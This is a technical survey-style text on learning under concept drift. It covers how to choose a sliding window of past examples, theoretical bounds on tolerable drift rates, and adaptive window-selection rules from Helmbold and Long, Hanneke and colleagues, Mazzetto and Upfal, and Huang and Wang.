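Path length, written V, is the sum of all step-to-step changes of the mean over the whole period. It is a common measure of how much a target moves, but knowing it helps little in choosing a window. To show this, Huang and Wang (2023) construct four patterns with path lengths of the same order in *A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity*. The table gives their patterns for a period of 1,000,000 steps, with V about 1,000 in each. The mean stays between 0 and 1, and σ is 1.

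| Pattern | How the mean moves | Quasi-stationary segments |
|---|---|---|
| Large zigzags | By 0.001 per step, in one direction for 100 steps at a time | About 10,000, each of 100 steps |
| Small zigzags | Up by 0.001, then down by 0.001, at alternate steps | 1 |
| Uneven zigzags | By 1 at each of the first 1,000 steps, then not at all | About 1,000 single steps, then one of 999,000 |
| Alternating steps | By 0.01 after every 10 steps, up and down in turn | About 100, each of 10,000 steps |

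A stretch of k steps is quasi-stationary if the mean varies within it by no more than about σ/√k, the standard deviation of an average of k readings. Movement that small doesn't matter much next to the noise. In the large zigzags, the mean moves by 0.1 in 100 steps, and an average of 100 readings has a standard deviation of 0.1. In the small zigzags, the mean never moves by more than 0.001, which is the standard deviation of an average of all 1,000,000 readings. A learner there can therefore treat the whole period as one segment and keep every reading.

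The same rule roughly reproduces the earlier results. With a steady drift of 0.01 per step, a segment can be up to about 22 steps long, compared with the best window of 27. A segment of 100 readings can contain a jump of 0.1, but no segment longer than one reading can contain a jump of 1.

Huang and Wang prove that a period of N steps with path length V has at most about 1 + N^(1/3)V^(2/3) segments, up to a constant that depends on the noise. Here that is about 10,000, so the large zigzags are close to the worst case for their path length. Some earlier definitions of a segment compared the noise with the path length inside the stretch, instead of with the largest difference between any two of its steps. Under such a definition, the small zigzags would also break up into about 10,000 segments, because after 100 steps their tiny movements add up to 0.1. (Huang and Wang use the number of segments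 to bound the total error of a method that chooses its own window.)

A window as long as the current segment is a safe choice, but not always the best. For the large zigzags, Huang and Wang specify the size of the steps and the length of each run, but not its direction. If the directions are random, the best window is about 175 readings, with an error of about 0.010, and much older readings help little because the mean has since drifted. If the runs strictly alternate up and down, the mean stays within a band 0.1 wide. The average of a very long archive then settles in the middle of the band, and its squared error averages about 0.0008, less than a tenth of the roughly 0.011 for a 100-reading window.

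No window works well at the start of the uneven zigzags. The mean switches between 0 and 1 at each step there, so the latest reading always comes from the wrong level, while the reading before it comes from the right one.

### When the mean follows a season

De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Prospective Learning*, study a similar case with two coins tossed alternately. The coin tossed at odd steps lands heads 20% of the time, and the one tossed at even steps lands heads 80% of the time. A learner who knows about the alternation can predict correctly 80% of the time. A window with an even number of tosses contains equally many from each coin, so it doesn't indicate which side is likelier next. A window with an odd number contains one extra toss from the coin that won't be tossed next. With m = 1, predicting a repeat of the last toss is right only 32% of the time.

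A yearly cycle is a slower version of the same problem. Suppose the mean rises and falls as a sine wave between −1 and 1 over 365 days, with one reading per day and σ = 1. The table gives the expected squared error for the next day, averaged over the year.

| Readings used | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Last 24 days (the best sliding window of less than a year) | 0.065 |
| Last 182 days | 0.71 |
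| Last 365 days | 0.50 |
| 81 days centred on the same date last year | 0.015 |
| 61 days centred on the same date in each of the last four years | 0.005 |

Over a few weeks, the cycle looks like steady drift, so the best sliding window is short. A half-year window is worse than a full-year one because its average lags enough to be often high when the mean is low. Averaging last year's readings from around the same date gives less than a quarter of the error of the best recent window. Those readings are closer to the target than last month's, and because they come from both sides of the date, their average doesn't lag behind the cycle. A window of recent examples can't include them without also including the misleading months in between. Pesaran and Timmermann make the same point about economic series with several breaks, noting that early data can be more useful than recent data if the parameters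 return to earlier values.

*Remember the past* (Lang, Lerch and colleagues, 2020) provides a real example, correcting temperature forecasts for 15 stations in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. The forecasts came from a physical model of the atmosphere whose errors vary with the season. The usual method fits the correction to a sliding window, here the last 40 days. Lang and colleagues compared it with a method that adds the 81 days around the same date in each of up to four earlier years. They also tested a single correction fitted to four full years, with coefficients that vary smoothly over the calendar year. Both multi-year methods improved the forecast score by about 3% to 5% at the median. This gain is much smaller than in the sine example, but the multi-year corrections were also stable, while those from the 40-day window jumped from day to day.

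The calendar-based correction solves the problem by making the date an input, so the relation between date, forecast and temperature can stay fixed even though the relation between forecast and temperature changes. Old examples then remain correct. De Silva and colleagues did this with neural networks. In one experiment, the correct labels for all inputs swapped every 20 steps. Networks that also received sines and cosines of the time eventually made almost no errors, while networks without them did far worse. But the main measure put learners that keep refitting at a disadvantage, because it held each learner's latest predictor fixed for the whole future. When De Silva and colleagues measured error step by step instead, it spiked for several learners without the time input when the labels swapped.

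Old seasons help only if the cycle repeats closely enough. If the whole curve in the sine example also shifts from one year to the next, the 81 readings from last year gain a drift error equal to that shift. Once the shift exceeds about 0.22, the last 24 days are the better choice. Lang and colleagues tested a real shift of this kind, a change in the resolution of the physical model in March 2016. In the plains and foothills, the multi-year methods still did better than the 40-day window. At the alpine stations, they lost their advantage in the two years after the change, when their training data came largely or entirely from the old version. They regained it in a later test with training data from both versions.

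## How fast a target may move and still be learned

The averages above moved in known patterns, so a short calculation gave the best window. Helmbold and Long assumed much less about the target. They fixed a maximum error rate ε and worked out how fast the target can drift before ERM on a window may exceed it. Their result holds for any class of finite VC dimension, any fixed distribution of inputs, and any path of the target that drifts no faster than this.

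### The theorem

The setting is realisable, with a class of VC dimension d, a drift rate Δ, and an adversary who picks the input distribution and all the targets in advance. The learner succeeds if, after some start-up period, it errs with probability at most ε at every step. The same start-up period must work for every choice the adversary could make.

Helmbold and Long proved that a learner succeeds if it picks the hypothesis that disagrees with the fewest of the last m examples, where m is of order (d/ε) log(1/ε), as long as Δ is at most a constant times ε²/(d log(1/ε)). With the constants from Helmbold and Long, the conditions are

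m ≥ (192d/ε) ln(192/ε) and Δ ≤ ε/(12(m+1)).

The condition on Δ lets the target move by at most about ε/12 over the whole window. Since the window must contain at least d/ε examples, up to constants and a logarithm, the target can move by at most about ε²/d per example. Halving the allowed error ε therefore cuts the maximum drift rate to about a quarter, and doubling the VC dimension d cuts it in half.

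The theorem's constants are very conservative. For thresholds, with d = 1 and ε = 0.1, it requires about 14,500 examples and a target that changes its answer on at most one input in 1.7 million per step. If a threshold rises steadily at that speed, ERM lags behind it by about 0.4% of inputs, so the 10% guarantee is more than 20 times too high. The theorem is useful for understanding how the tolerable drift depends on ε and d, but much less useful for choosing m in practice.

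The formula for m contains d and ε but not Δ. Helmbold and Long point out that the learner therefore doesn't need to know the drift rate, although aiming for a particular ε amounts to assuming that the drift is slow enough to achieve it.

### Why the fewest disagreements are enough

The proof compares ERM's choice, ĥ, with the present target, f. The expected number of outdated labels in the window is at most m(m+1)Δ/2, which the condition on Δ keeps within mε/24. The actual number can be higher, but a Chernoff bound, which limits the probability that a count of independent events far exceeds its mean, shows that it exceeds mε/12 with probability at most ε/6.

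Since f belongs to the class, ERM could have picked it, so ĥ disagrees with no more labels than f does. Wherever ĥ and f differ, one of them disagrees with the recorded label, so they differ on at most mε/12 + mε/12 = mε/6 of the inputs in the window.

The argument now involves only a fixed function f and m independent inputs from a fixed distribution, as in ordinary learning without drift, and no longer depends on the old labels. ĥ could still be a bad hypothesis if it differs from f on more than ε/3 of all inputs but on no more than ε/6 of the inputs in the window. A 1989 theorem by Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth implies that, for a window this long, the chance that the class contains any such hypothesis is at most ε/3.

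If neither bad event happens, ĥ errs on at most ε/3 of inputs. The probability of a mistake is then at most ε/6 + ε/3 + ε/3, which is less than ε.

The theorem of Blumer and colleagues saves a factor of 1/ε over a more obvious proof that requires the window to give an accurate estimate of every hypothesis's error. Such estimates take about d/ε² examples, which would reduce the tolerable drift to about ε³/d. ERM can work without accurate estimates for bad hypotheses, as long as they don't look good on the window. If a hypothesis errs on 2% of inputs, the chance that it errs on 1% or fewer of 2,000 examples is below 1%. By contrast, estimating an error rate near 50% to within one percentage point, with 99% confidence, takes about 17,000 examples.

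### Clean labels and noisy labels

The proof uses realisability to show that ERM could have picked f. Without that assumption, even the best hypothesis in the class may disagree with many labels, and the saving disappears. Helmbold and Long remark that a modified proof works in the agnostic setting, where it guarantees an error within ε of the best hypothesis's error if Δ is at most a constant times ε³/(d log(1/ε)).

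Both rates follow from adding a statistical error to a drift error and minimising the sum over m. Without constants and logarithms, the calculation is:

| | Realisable | Agnostic |
|---|---|---|
| Sum to minimise | d/m + mΔ | √(d/m) + mΔ |
| Derivative set to zero | −d/m² + Δ = 0 | −√d/(2m^(3/2)) + Δ = 0 |
| Best m | (d/Δ)^(1/2) | (d/(4Δ²))^(1/3) |
| Smallest sum | 2(dΔ)^(1/2) | 1.9(dΔ)^(1/3) |
| Largest Δ for a sum of ε | ε²/(4d) | 4ε³/(27d) |

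The error thus grows as the square root of dΔ in the realisable setting and as the cube root in the agnostic setting, where it means the excess over the best hypothesis. For d = 10, the formulas give these values:

| Drift rate Δ | Realisable: best m | Realisable: bound | Agnostic: best m | Agnostic: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100 | 0.20 | 136 | 0.41 |
| 0.00001 | 1,000 | 0.02 | 2,900 | 0.09 |
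| 0.0000001 | 10,000 | 0.002 | 63,000 | 0.019 |

The gap between the realisable and agnostic settings widens as drift slows. When the drift becomes a hundred times slower, the realisable bound falls by a factor of 10 and the agnostic bound by a factor of less than 5.

A learner needs a longer window when labels are noisy because each example gives less evidence about which hypothesis is better. Suppose the learner has to choose between thresholds of 0.60 and 0.64, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and labels are clean. A single example between the two thresholds shows which is right, and the chance that 100 examples include none is under 2%. Suppose instead that the choice is between "everything is spam" and "nothing is spam", and 52% of messages are spam. The better rule is again more accurate by 4 percentage points. But after 100 messages the learner still picks the worse rule about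 a third of the time, and it takes about 2,500 messages to bring that chance down to 2%. Because the window is longer, the learner has to accept more drift. At Δ = 0.00001, the drift term rises from 0.01 in the realisable setting to 0.03 in the agnostic one.

Milder noise does less harm. If an annotator flips 20% of labels at random, an example between 0.60 and 0.64 still supports the right threshold 80% of the time. The learner then needs a few times as many examples as with clean labels, no matter how close the thresholds are. The cube root applies to the worst case, in which the labels are close to coin flips on many inputs.

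Inspecting more items per day on Helmbold and Long's assembly line makes Δ smaller, so the formulas can also be used to calculate how many daily inspections a given bound requires. Suppose the line changes by 0.1% of inputs per day and its owner inspects 100 items a day, so Δ is 0.00001. With d = 10, halving the bound takes 400 inspections a day in the realisable setting and 800 in the agnostic setting. In both cases, the best window then covers half as many days.

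### The water trucks

Helmbold and Long showed that for some classes, no method can tolerate much faster drift than ERM on a window. They explain why with a water truck that rolls slowly down a dusty road and is either spraying or empty, with equal probability. Every minute, someone picks a random point on the road, and the learner has to say whether it is wet before looking. Points ahead of the truck are dry. The first time a point behind the truck comes up, the learner can only guess. After that, it knows whether the truck is spraying and makes no more mistakes.

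One truck causes half a mistake on average, so the proof uses n trucks on n roads, each spraying or empty independently of the others. Together the roads make up all possible inputs, in equal shares. In each step, every truck advances over a fraction Δ/n of all inputs, so the target changes on at most Δ of them. After t steps, the next input has a probability tΔ of lying behind some truck. The learner has to guess if no earlier input fell behind that same truck. At step i after the start, an input falls there with probability iΔ/n, so the chance that none did is about e^(−t²Δ/(2n)). The probability of a mistake is therefore at least about

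½ × tΔ × e^(−t²Δ/(2n)).

Suppose an adversary picks n regions of the input space and flips a coin for each to decide whether its labels will change. The change starts t steps before the test and spreads gradually through the chosen regions, so that each step reaches a further fraction Δ of all inputs, counting the regions where the coin ruled a change out. If t is small, the change has reached few inputs, and if t is large, the learner has probably seen an example that reveals the coin flip in most regions. The adversary does best at t = √(n/Δ), where the learner errs with probability of at least about 0.3√(nΔ). For n = 10 and Δ = 0.00001, the change starts 1,000 steps before the test and reaches 1% of the inputs, and any learner errs with probability of at least about 0.003. Examples from before the change don't help, because their labels are the same however the coins land.

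The possible wet stretches form a class of VC dimension n. With a more careful calculation, Helmbold and Long proved that no algorithm, even with unlimited computing power, can keep the error within ε on this class if Δ is at least e⁴ε²/n (about 55ε²/n), for any ε up to about 0.135. The same limit applies to half-spaces in n dimensions, which compare a weighted sum of n features with a cutoff. The limit is half as large for boxes, which require each of n features to lie within its own range. The VC dimension is n + 1 for half-spaces and 2n for boxes, so ERM on a window tolerates the fastest possible drift for these classes, up to a constant and a factor of log(1/ε).

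However, that constant is enormous. For the truck class with n = 10 and ε = 0.1, the theorem guarantees success for drift rates up to about 0.00000006, while the lower bound rules it out only from 0.055 upwards, a rate nearly a million times higher. Together, the two results show how the tolerable drift changes with ε and n, but not how large it is in any particular problem.

Not every class has such a limit. Suppose the setting is realisable and the class contains only "everything is spam" and "nothing is spam". These two hypotheses disagree on every input, so the target cannot change if Δ is below 1, and one example is enough to identify it permanently. This class has VC dimension 1, as thresholds do, but its target cannot move gradually.

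### Drifting inputs and sharper rates

Helmbold and Long kept the distribution of inputs fixed, while Bartlett (1992), in *Learning with a Slowly Changing Distribution*, let it change slowly and kept the correct labels the same. The upper bound on the error falls as d/t at first, where t is the number of examples so far, and then levels off at a floor that grows with the square root of the drift rate. The error doesn't vanish, because inputs can move into a region the learner has rarely seen, where its hypothesis may be wrong.

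Bartlett also introduced a model in which the joint distribution of inputs and labels drifts, which includes the agnostic setting. Barve and Long (1997), in *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions*, analysed both models, measuring drift in total variation. For the joint distribution, they proved that a drift rate of order ε³/(d log(1/ε)) is slow enough for a learner to come within ε of the best hypothesis, and that the rate must be at most order ε³/d. Helmbold and Long had wondered whether their agnostic result could be improved, and these bounds show that it could be improved by at most a logarithmic factor.

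For a fixed target with clean labels and drifting inputs, the tolerable drift rate is of order ε²/(d log(1/ε)), the same as for a moving target with fixed inputs. Barve and Long showed that any algorithm whose hypothesis agrees with all the examples tolerates this rate. *Tracking a Drifting Concept in a Changing Environment* describes a general-purpose algorithm for targets and inputs that drift together. Its error is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible.

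Long's *The Complexity of Learning According to Two Models of a Drifting Environment* (1999) removed the logarithm from the realisable rate. As Hanneke and colleagues explain, this gives a tolerable drift rate of order ε²/d after a start-up period of order d/ε examples. The method uses a modified one-inclusion graph rather than ERM. The one-inclusion graph is an older strategy for fixed targets that predicts one label at a time without committing to a hypothesis.

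The older strategy lists every way the class can label the m labelled inputs and the new one together. It links two labellings if they differ on exactly one input, and gives each link a direction so that at most d links lead away from any labelling. Often only one labelling fits the m known labels, and the strategy uses it to predict the new label. If two fit, they differ only on the new input, and the strategy uses the one the link points to. At most d links lead away from the correct labelling, so the strategy would err on at most d of the m + 1 inputs if each in turn were the new one. Since the examples are i.i.d., the new input is equally likely to be any of them, and the probability of a mistake is at most d/(m+1), with no logarithmic factor. Under drift, the recorded labels may not match any single labelling in the class, so the strategy needs modifying.

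Mazzetto and Upfal also credit Long with an error of order (dΔ)^(1/3) in the agnostic case, again without a logarithm, and note that this rate is tight. Helmbold and Long observe that their upper bounds extend from yes/no labels to bounded real-valued predictions, such as the output of a neural network of fixed architecture. For these predictions, the loss is absolute error and another measure of complexity replaces d. Helmbold and Long had no general lower bound for this case.

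All these limits apply to a target that may move in any direction at each step. Bartlett, Ben-David and Kulkarni (2000), in *Learning Changing Concepts by Exploiting the Structure of Change*, studied targets whose changes are restricted, for example to be arbitrary but rare, or small on average. Restricting how the target moves can remove the limit on its speed altogether. If a threshold is known to rise at a constant speed, the learner can fit its starting point and speed together, as with the straight line fitted to a steadily drifting average, and the error keeps falling as examples accumulate.

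### When the drift speeds up and slows down

A single Δ has to cover the fastest change that ever occurs. But Helmbold and Long's proof only needs the disagreements between the present target and the past ones to add up to at most mε/24 over the window. It doesn't matter how the changes are distributed over the steps. Hanneke and colleagues use this to derive a bound for a drift limit Δₜ that varies from step to step. The probability of a mistake is at most a constant times

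the minimum over m of [A(m) + (d/m) log(m/d)],

where A(m) is their averaged sum of steps from earlier, with the limits Δₜ in place of the actual steps. If Δₜ always equals Δ, the result is of order √(dΔ log(1/Δ)), close to the earlier rate.

The advantage is largest when changes are rare. Suppose d = 10, and the target changes completely once every 10,000 steps and stays still in between. If the learner knows when the last change happened, it can use only the n examples seen since then. That window has no drift error, so the bound is about 10/n, leaving out constants and logarithms. Capped at 1, the bound averages about 0.008 over the cycle. A target that moved by the same average amount, 0.0001, at every step would have a bound of 0.06 all the time.

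The limits on the target's movement may also shrink over time. If Δₜ = 1/t, the total possible movement is infinite, so the target may never settle. But at step 100,000, Δₜ is 0.00001, and with d = 10 the best window is about 1,000 examples and the bound is about 0.02. At step 10,000,000, the window is ten times longer and the bound ten times smaller. The window keeps growing, but it covers a shrinking share of all past examples.

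Hanneke and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the sum of the limits Δₜ up to step T grows more slowly than T, some algorithm's expected number of mistakes also grows more slowly than T, so its mistake rate tends to zero. For lines through the origin in the plane, with inputs spread evenly around a circle, this condition is also necessary. To see why, let a coin flip decide at each step whether the line stays where it is or rotates far enough to change a fraction Δₜ of the labels. No learner can predict the coin, so every learner errs on at least Δₜ/2 of inputs on average. The mistake rate therefore can't tend to zero unless the average of Δₜ does.

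Choosing m with this formula requires all the limits Δₜ, which are seldom known. Hanneke and colleagues also give a method that chooses its window from the data and achieves nearly the same bound.

### The cost of finding the best hypothesis

So far the learner has had unlimited time to find the hypothesis with the fewest disagreements. For thresholds, the learner can do this quickly by sorting the scores in the window and counting the mistakes at each possible cutoff. For half-spaces or boxes with many features, no fast method is known. Finding a hypothesis with no disagreements, when one exists, is much easier. For a box, the learner can take the smallest one that contains all the positive examples. But drift leaves contradictory labels in the window, so there may be no such hypothesis.

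Helmbold and Long avoid this problem by drawing small random subsamples from the window. If the best hypothesis is right on every example in a subsample, the easy method can find a hypothesis that fits that subsample perfectly. The learner tries many subsamples and keeps the hypothesis with the fewest disagreements on the whole window. The number of examples the best hypothesis gets wrong is unknown, so the learner tries each possible number and adjusts the subsample size to match.

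Suppose the window has 1,000 examples, d = 10, and the best hypothesis gets 5 of them wrong. The formula gives a subsample size of about 650 draws, with repeats allowed. About 4% of such subsamples avoid all five, so a few hundred attempts will almost certainly include several that do. But the guarantee is weak, because the final hypothesis can have up to 7d + 1 times the smallest possible number of disagreements, which here is 355 out of 1,000.

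Because of the factor 7d + 1, the tolerable drift falls from about ε²/d to about ε²/d², ignoring logarithmic factors. Reducing the factor significantly would be hard, at least for boxes. Kearns and Li showed in 1988 that doing so would also lead to a better approximation for set cover, the problem of choosing the fewest sets that together contain every item. When Helmbold and Long wrote, nobody had significantly improved that approximation since the 1970s. They left open whether some other efficient method could track boxes and half-spaces better.

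Helmbold and Long's definition of efficient tracking also requires that the storage used between steps not grow with the number of steps, so an efficient learner can't in general keep every past example. A sliding window meets this requirement automatically.

Hanneke and colleagues closed most of the gap in one case, half-spaces whose boundary passes through the origin, with inputs spread evenly over a sphere. The table compares the error rates in this case, without constants and logarithms:

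| Method | Fast? | Error | d = 10, Δ = 0.00001 | d = 1,000, Δ = 0.0000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact ERM on a window | No | (dΔ)^(1/2) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Random subsamples | Yes | dΔ^(1/2) | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| An earlier variant of the perceptron | Yes | (dΔ)^(1/4) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Hanneke and colleagues | Yes | (dΔ)^(1/2) | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Hanneke and colleagues first use a version of the perceptron, a simple method that adjusts the boundary after each mistake, to get a hypothesis with an error of at most 1/16. They then refine it in rounds. In each round, the learner uses only inputs in a narrow band around its current boundary, because a nearly correct hypothesis makes most of its mistakes there. It considers only boundaries close to the current one and minimises a penalty that is smoother than a count of mistakes, which a computer can do quickly. Each round halves the error bound and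 the band's width. The rounds stop when another would take so long that drift would cancel the gain.

The procedure uses batches of about √(d/Δ) examples, again ignoring constants and logarithms. This is also the length of the best window in the realisable setting. While the learner works through one batch, it predicts with the hypothesis from the previous batch. If the target occasionally jumps to a completely different one, each jump spoils the predictions for about one batch.

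The method also needs fewer labels because, apart from those used for the initial perceptron, it requests them only for examples in the band. The expected share of examples that need a label is of order √(dΔ), up to logarithmic factors, so slower drift reduces the number of labels needed as well as the prediction error. But the proof relies on the inputs being evenly spread. The perceptron variant works for a wider family of distributions, which may themselves drift, and Hanneke and colleagues don't know whether their guarantee extends to that family.

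## Choosing the window when the drift is unknown

The formulas so far require the target's drift rate, the limits on its steps, or the date and size of a jump. A learner seldom has any of these, and with one example per step it usually can't estimate them.

Mazzetto and Upfal say that it is often impossible to estimate the drift explicitly. For example, suppose a learner has one of two archives of mail. In the first, every message is spam with probability 50%. In the second, someone tossed a coin in advance for each step to decide whether that step's message was certain to be spam or certain to be legitimate. The first archive has no drift, while the distribution in the second changes completely at about half of the steps. But the labels in both look like a series of coin flips, so the learner cannot tell which archive it has, however much data it sees.

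A learner can still choose the window size m without knowing the drift. It only has to judge whether a longer window does worse than a shorter one, and it has the data for both.

### Lengthening the window until a difference shows

The usual approach adapts a method that Lepski published in 1991 for deciding how widely to average noisy points when estimating a curve. The learner starts with a short window, which is up to date but noisy, and lengthens it step by step. It prefers the longer window as long as the results from the longer and shorter windows differ by no more than chance would explain. Once they differ by more, the learner stops, because some of the older examples probably come from different conditions.

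The earlier case of a steadily rising mean shows why this works. If the mean rises by Δ per step, the average of the last m readings and the average of the last 2m differ by mΔ/2 in expectation. Noise gives this difference a standard deviation of σ/√(2m). Suppose the learner stops when the difference exceeds z standard deviations. The expected difference reaches that level at

m = (2z²σ²/Δ²)^(1/3).

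The best window was close to the cube root of 2σ²/Δ². The stopping point matches this formula when z = 1 and is 1.6 times as long when z = 2. For a given z, the ratio is the same at every drift rate, although the learner never used Δ.

The actual stopping point varies by chance. With normally distributed noise, σ = 1, Δ = 0.01 and z = 2, a learner that doubles its window each time stops at 64 readings in 56% of cases. A window of that size has a mean squared error of 0.121, about twice the minimum of 0.057. In 23% of cases the learner stops at 16 readings or fewer, mostly by chance, because each of the first five comparisons has about a 5% chance, or slightly more, of raising an alarm. Rules with a guarantee avoid these early stops by using higher thresholds, so that all the comparisons are reliable at once.

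### Counting mistakes in the realisable setting

When some hypothesis is perfectly right at every moment, the learner can choose its window by counting mistakes. The present target disagrees only with outdated labels, and under steady drift a window of m examples contains at most about m²Δ/2 of these on average. At the best window length, √(d/Δ), this bound is d/2 regardless of the drift rate. With d = 10, it is about five outdated labels, both for a window of 1,000 when Δ is 0.00001 and for a window of 10,000 when the drift is a hundred times slower. The learner can therefore lengthen its window until every hypothesis makes more than a few mistakes.

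Hanneke and colleagues turn this into the following rule:

1. For a stretch of the last k examples, set a limit on mistakes of K(d ln(k/d) + ln(1/δ)). Here δ is the accepted probability of failure, K is a constant, and ln(k/d) counts as 1 if it is smaller than that.
2. Find the largest m for which some hypothesis stays below the limit on the last m examples and on every shorter recent stretch.
3. For that m, express each hypothesis's mistakes on each stretch as a share of the limit. Choose the hypothesis whose largest share is lowest.

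With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen hypothesis has an error of at most a constant times

the minimum over m of [A(m) + (d ln(m/d) + ln(1/δ))/m],

where A(m) is again the averaged sum of steps. This is nearly the bound from before that required all the limits Δₜ.

To prove it, Hanneke and colleagues consider the longest window on which the present target stays within the limits. The rule's window is at least as long, because the present target is one of the hypotheses the rule can choose. The rule's window may be much longer, but the limits apply to every shorter stretch as well, so the chosen hypothesis also stays within the limit on the target's window. As in Helmbold and Long's proof, the hypothesis and the target therefore differ on few inputs, and the hypothesis has a low error.

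The proof sets K to 145c², where c is an unspecified constant of at least 1. Even with c = 1, d = 1 and δ = 0.05, a hypothesis that is wrong on every example would pass on any stretch shorter than about 1,500 examples, because the limit on mistakes exceeds the length of the stretch.

The rule also depends on clean labels. If an annotator flips 10% of them at random, even the correct hypothesis makes a number of mistakes that grows in proportion to the window, while the limit grows only logarithmically. With the same constants, the window stops growing at about 18,600 examples even if the target never moves.

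### Doubling the window in the agnostic setting

Mazzetto and Upfal allow noisy labels and compare two windows instead of counting mistakes. Let b(m) be an upper bound on the statistical error for a window of m. Their rule is:

1. Start with m = 1.
2. If the archive has fewer than 2m examples, return m.
3. For each hypothesis, compare its average loss on the last m examples with its average loss on the last 2m. Take the largest difference over the whole class.
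4. If this difference is at most 4b(m), double m and go back to step 2. Otherwise return m.

The learner then runs ERM on the window the rule returns. If the data has no drift, then with probability at least 1 − δ the rule keeps doubling the window until it reaches the end of the archive. For an archive of 1,000,000 examples, it then returns a window of 524,288, the largest power of two that fits, after 19 comparisons.

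For yes/no labels, step 3 takes only one run of ERM if the class contains the opposite of each of its hypotheses. The learner takes the last 2m examples, flips the labels of the newer half, and finds the hypothesis with the fewest mistakes. A hypothesis that fits both the older labels and the flipped newer ones must do badly on the true newer labels, so a good fit is evidence of change. Suppose the older half follows a threshold of 0.4 and the newer half one of 0.6. The hypothesis with threshold 0.4 gets none of the older examples wrong and 80% of the flipped ones, or 40% overall. The largest difference in a hypothesis's error rate between the last m and the last 2m examples equals one half minus the lowest error rate on the partly flipped set, which here is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1.

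The guarantee compares the result with the oracle window, which a learner would choose if it knew the drift. Let L(m) be the largest distance between the present and any of the last m steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap G between average loss on the chosen window and present expected loss is at most a constant times

the minimum over m of [√(d/m) + L(m) + √(ln(ln(m+1)/δ)/m)].

The last term accounts for unlucky samples and for testing several windows. The testing adds little because doubling the window size each time keeps the number of tests low. Hanneke and Yang had asked in 2019 whether any method could choose m this well without knowing the drift.

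The proof has to show that the rule neither continues nor stops at the wrong time. Suppose first that the measured difference is at most 4b(m), so the rule continues. Each window's averages may be off by that window's statistical error, so the true distance between the two windows is at most 4b(m) + b(m) + b(2m), or about 5.7b(m). Doubling the window can therefore add at most that much drift error, while the statistical error falls by about 0.29b(m). The proof uses a bound that counts the statistical error 21 times, so that part of the bound falls by about 6.1b(m), slightly more than the drift error can grow.

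If the difference exceeds 4b(m), the rule stops, and the true distance between the two windows is more than 2b(m). If all of the last 2m steps were within b(m) of the present, both windows would be too, and they could be at most 2b(m) apart. So at least one of those steps is more than b(m) from the present, and every window of length 2m or more contains it. The bound for any such window therefore includes a drift term larger than b(m), and cannot be much better than the bound for the window the learner already has.

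The constants in the proof are large. For any m, including the oracle window, the proof shows that G is at most the larger of 30b(m) + L(m) and 22L(m).

### How cautious the threshold is

The bound b(m) contains two constants that depend on the class, one for the expected statistical error and one for unlucky samples. With both set to 1 and δ = 0.05, b(m) is about 6.1/√m, so the threshold 4b(m) is about 24.5/√m. The measured difference cannot exceed 0.5, because the last m examples make up half of the last 2m. As a result, even a complete change cannot be detected until 4,096 steps after it happens.

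| m | Threshold 4b(m) | Change in error needed between halves | Typical chance variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.76 | 1.52 (impossible) | 0.022 |
| 4,096 | 0.38 | 0.77 | 0.011 |
| 16,384 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.006 |
| 65,536 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.003 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.001 |

The third column gives the threshold, which is the amount by which some hypothesis's error must differ between the older and newer halves of the last 2m examples. The last column gives the standard deviation of that difference for a single hypothesis that errs half the time. The threshold has to be larger than this standard deviation because it covers all hypotheses and window lengths at once, but it is about 70 times larger, which is far more than most users would want.

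The delay matters most after an abrupt change. Suppose all mail was legitimate until some moment and all of it has been spam since. The test can't detect this until about 3,140 new messages have arrived. Before then, the rule doubles its window past the change and, with a long archive, returns a window made up mostly of messages from before the change. A practical version would use a much lower threshold, which the proof doesn't cover.

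### Testing the solution instead of the distribution

Huang and Wang compare the hypotheses that ERM picks, rather than the average losses of every hypothesis in the class:

1. For each candidate window m, find the hypothesis with the lowest average loss on the last m examples.
2. For each shorter candidate i, measure how much worse this hypothesis does on the last i examples than the one fitted to those i examples.
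3. If the difference is within a threshold τ(i) for every i, the window m passes.
4. Use the longest window that passes.

Huang and Wang summarise this as "expansion until proven guilty". The threshold falls as i grows because a longer stretch gives a more reliable test. With d parameters at step t, the threshold is of order d ln(t)/i if the expected loss curves upwards around a single minimum, as squared loss usually does, and of order √(d ln(t)/i) under weaker assumptions.

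For averages under squared loss, the difference in step 2 is proportional to the squared distance between the two averages, so the test reduces to Lepski's. For other problems, comparing losses has an advantage over Lepski's method, which compares the solutions themselves. Comparing solutions makes little sense if very different ones have the same loss.

Huang and Wang's test also ignores some harmless drift. When the sensor in the earlier example becomes noisier, a large enough rise in expected loss makes Mazzetto and Upfal's rule stop. Huang and Wang's test compares both hypotheses on the same noisier readings, so the increase largely cancels out.

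The guarantee depends on the longest recent stretch in which every distribution matches the latest one to within the statistical error. If this stretch has length k, then with high probability the chosen hypothesis has excess risk at most a constant times τ(k) on the latest distribution. All windows within the stretch agree to within that error, so the window of length k passes every test, and the rule chooses a window at least that long. If it chooses a longer one, that window has also passed the test on the last k examples, so its hypothesis does nearly as well on those examples as the best hypothesis.

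Testing every possible window would require fitting a model for each one. A faster version tries only lengths of 1, 2, 4 and so on, plus the previously chosen window extended by the newest step. It permanently discards everything older, which saves memory. But after a false alarm the learner has to rebuild its window one step at a time, and it can't reuse old examples if an earlier concept returns.

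### Choosing the threshold

Huang and Wang's theorems for particular losses guarantee that a large enough threshold constant exists, but don't give its value. Their general theorem requires the threshold to be at least 6e^(5ε) times a bound on the statistical error, where ε allows for differences in steepness between two loss functions. Huang and Wang use ε = ln 2 to compare sample losses with expected losses in the squared-loss case, which makes the factor 192.

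Huang and Wang set the constant separately for each experiment, using 0.3 for a simulated regression, 0.5 for a simulated linear optimisation problem, 10 for electricity demand and 5 for hospital staffing. These values aren't directly comparable, because the right constant depends on the scale of the losses and the amount of noise. For a single average with σ = 1, a constant of 0.3 would let the averages over two windows differ by about two standard deviations of the shorter window's average at step 1,000. Huang and Wang acknowledge that their thresholds require knowing the noise and the class, and they leave thresholds that adapt to them for future work.

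The user still has to tune a constant, but this is easier than choosing m. In the example of the steadily rising mean, doubling the threshold makes the window only 1.6 times as long. The constant also doesn't need to change with the drift rate, as m does.

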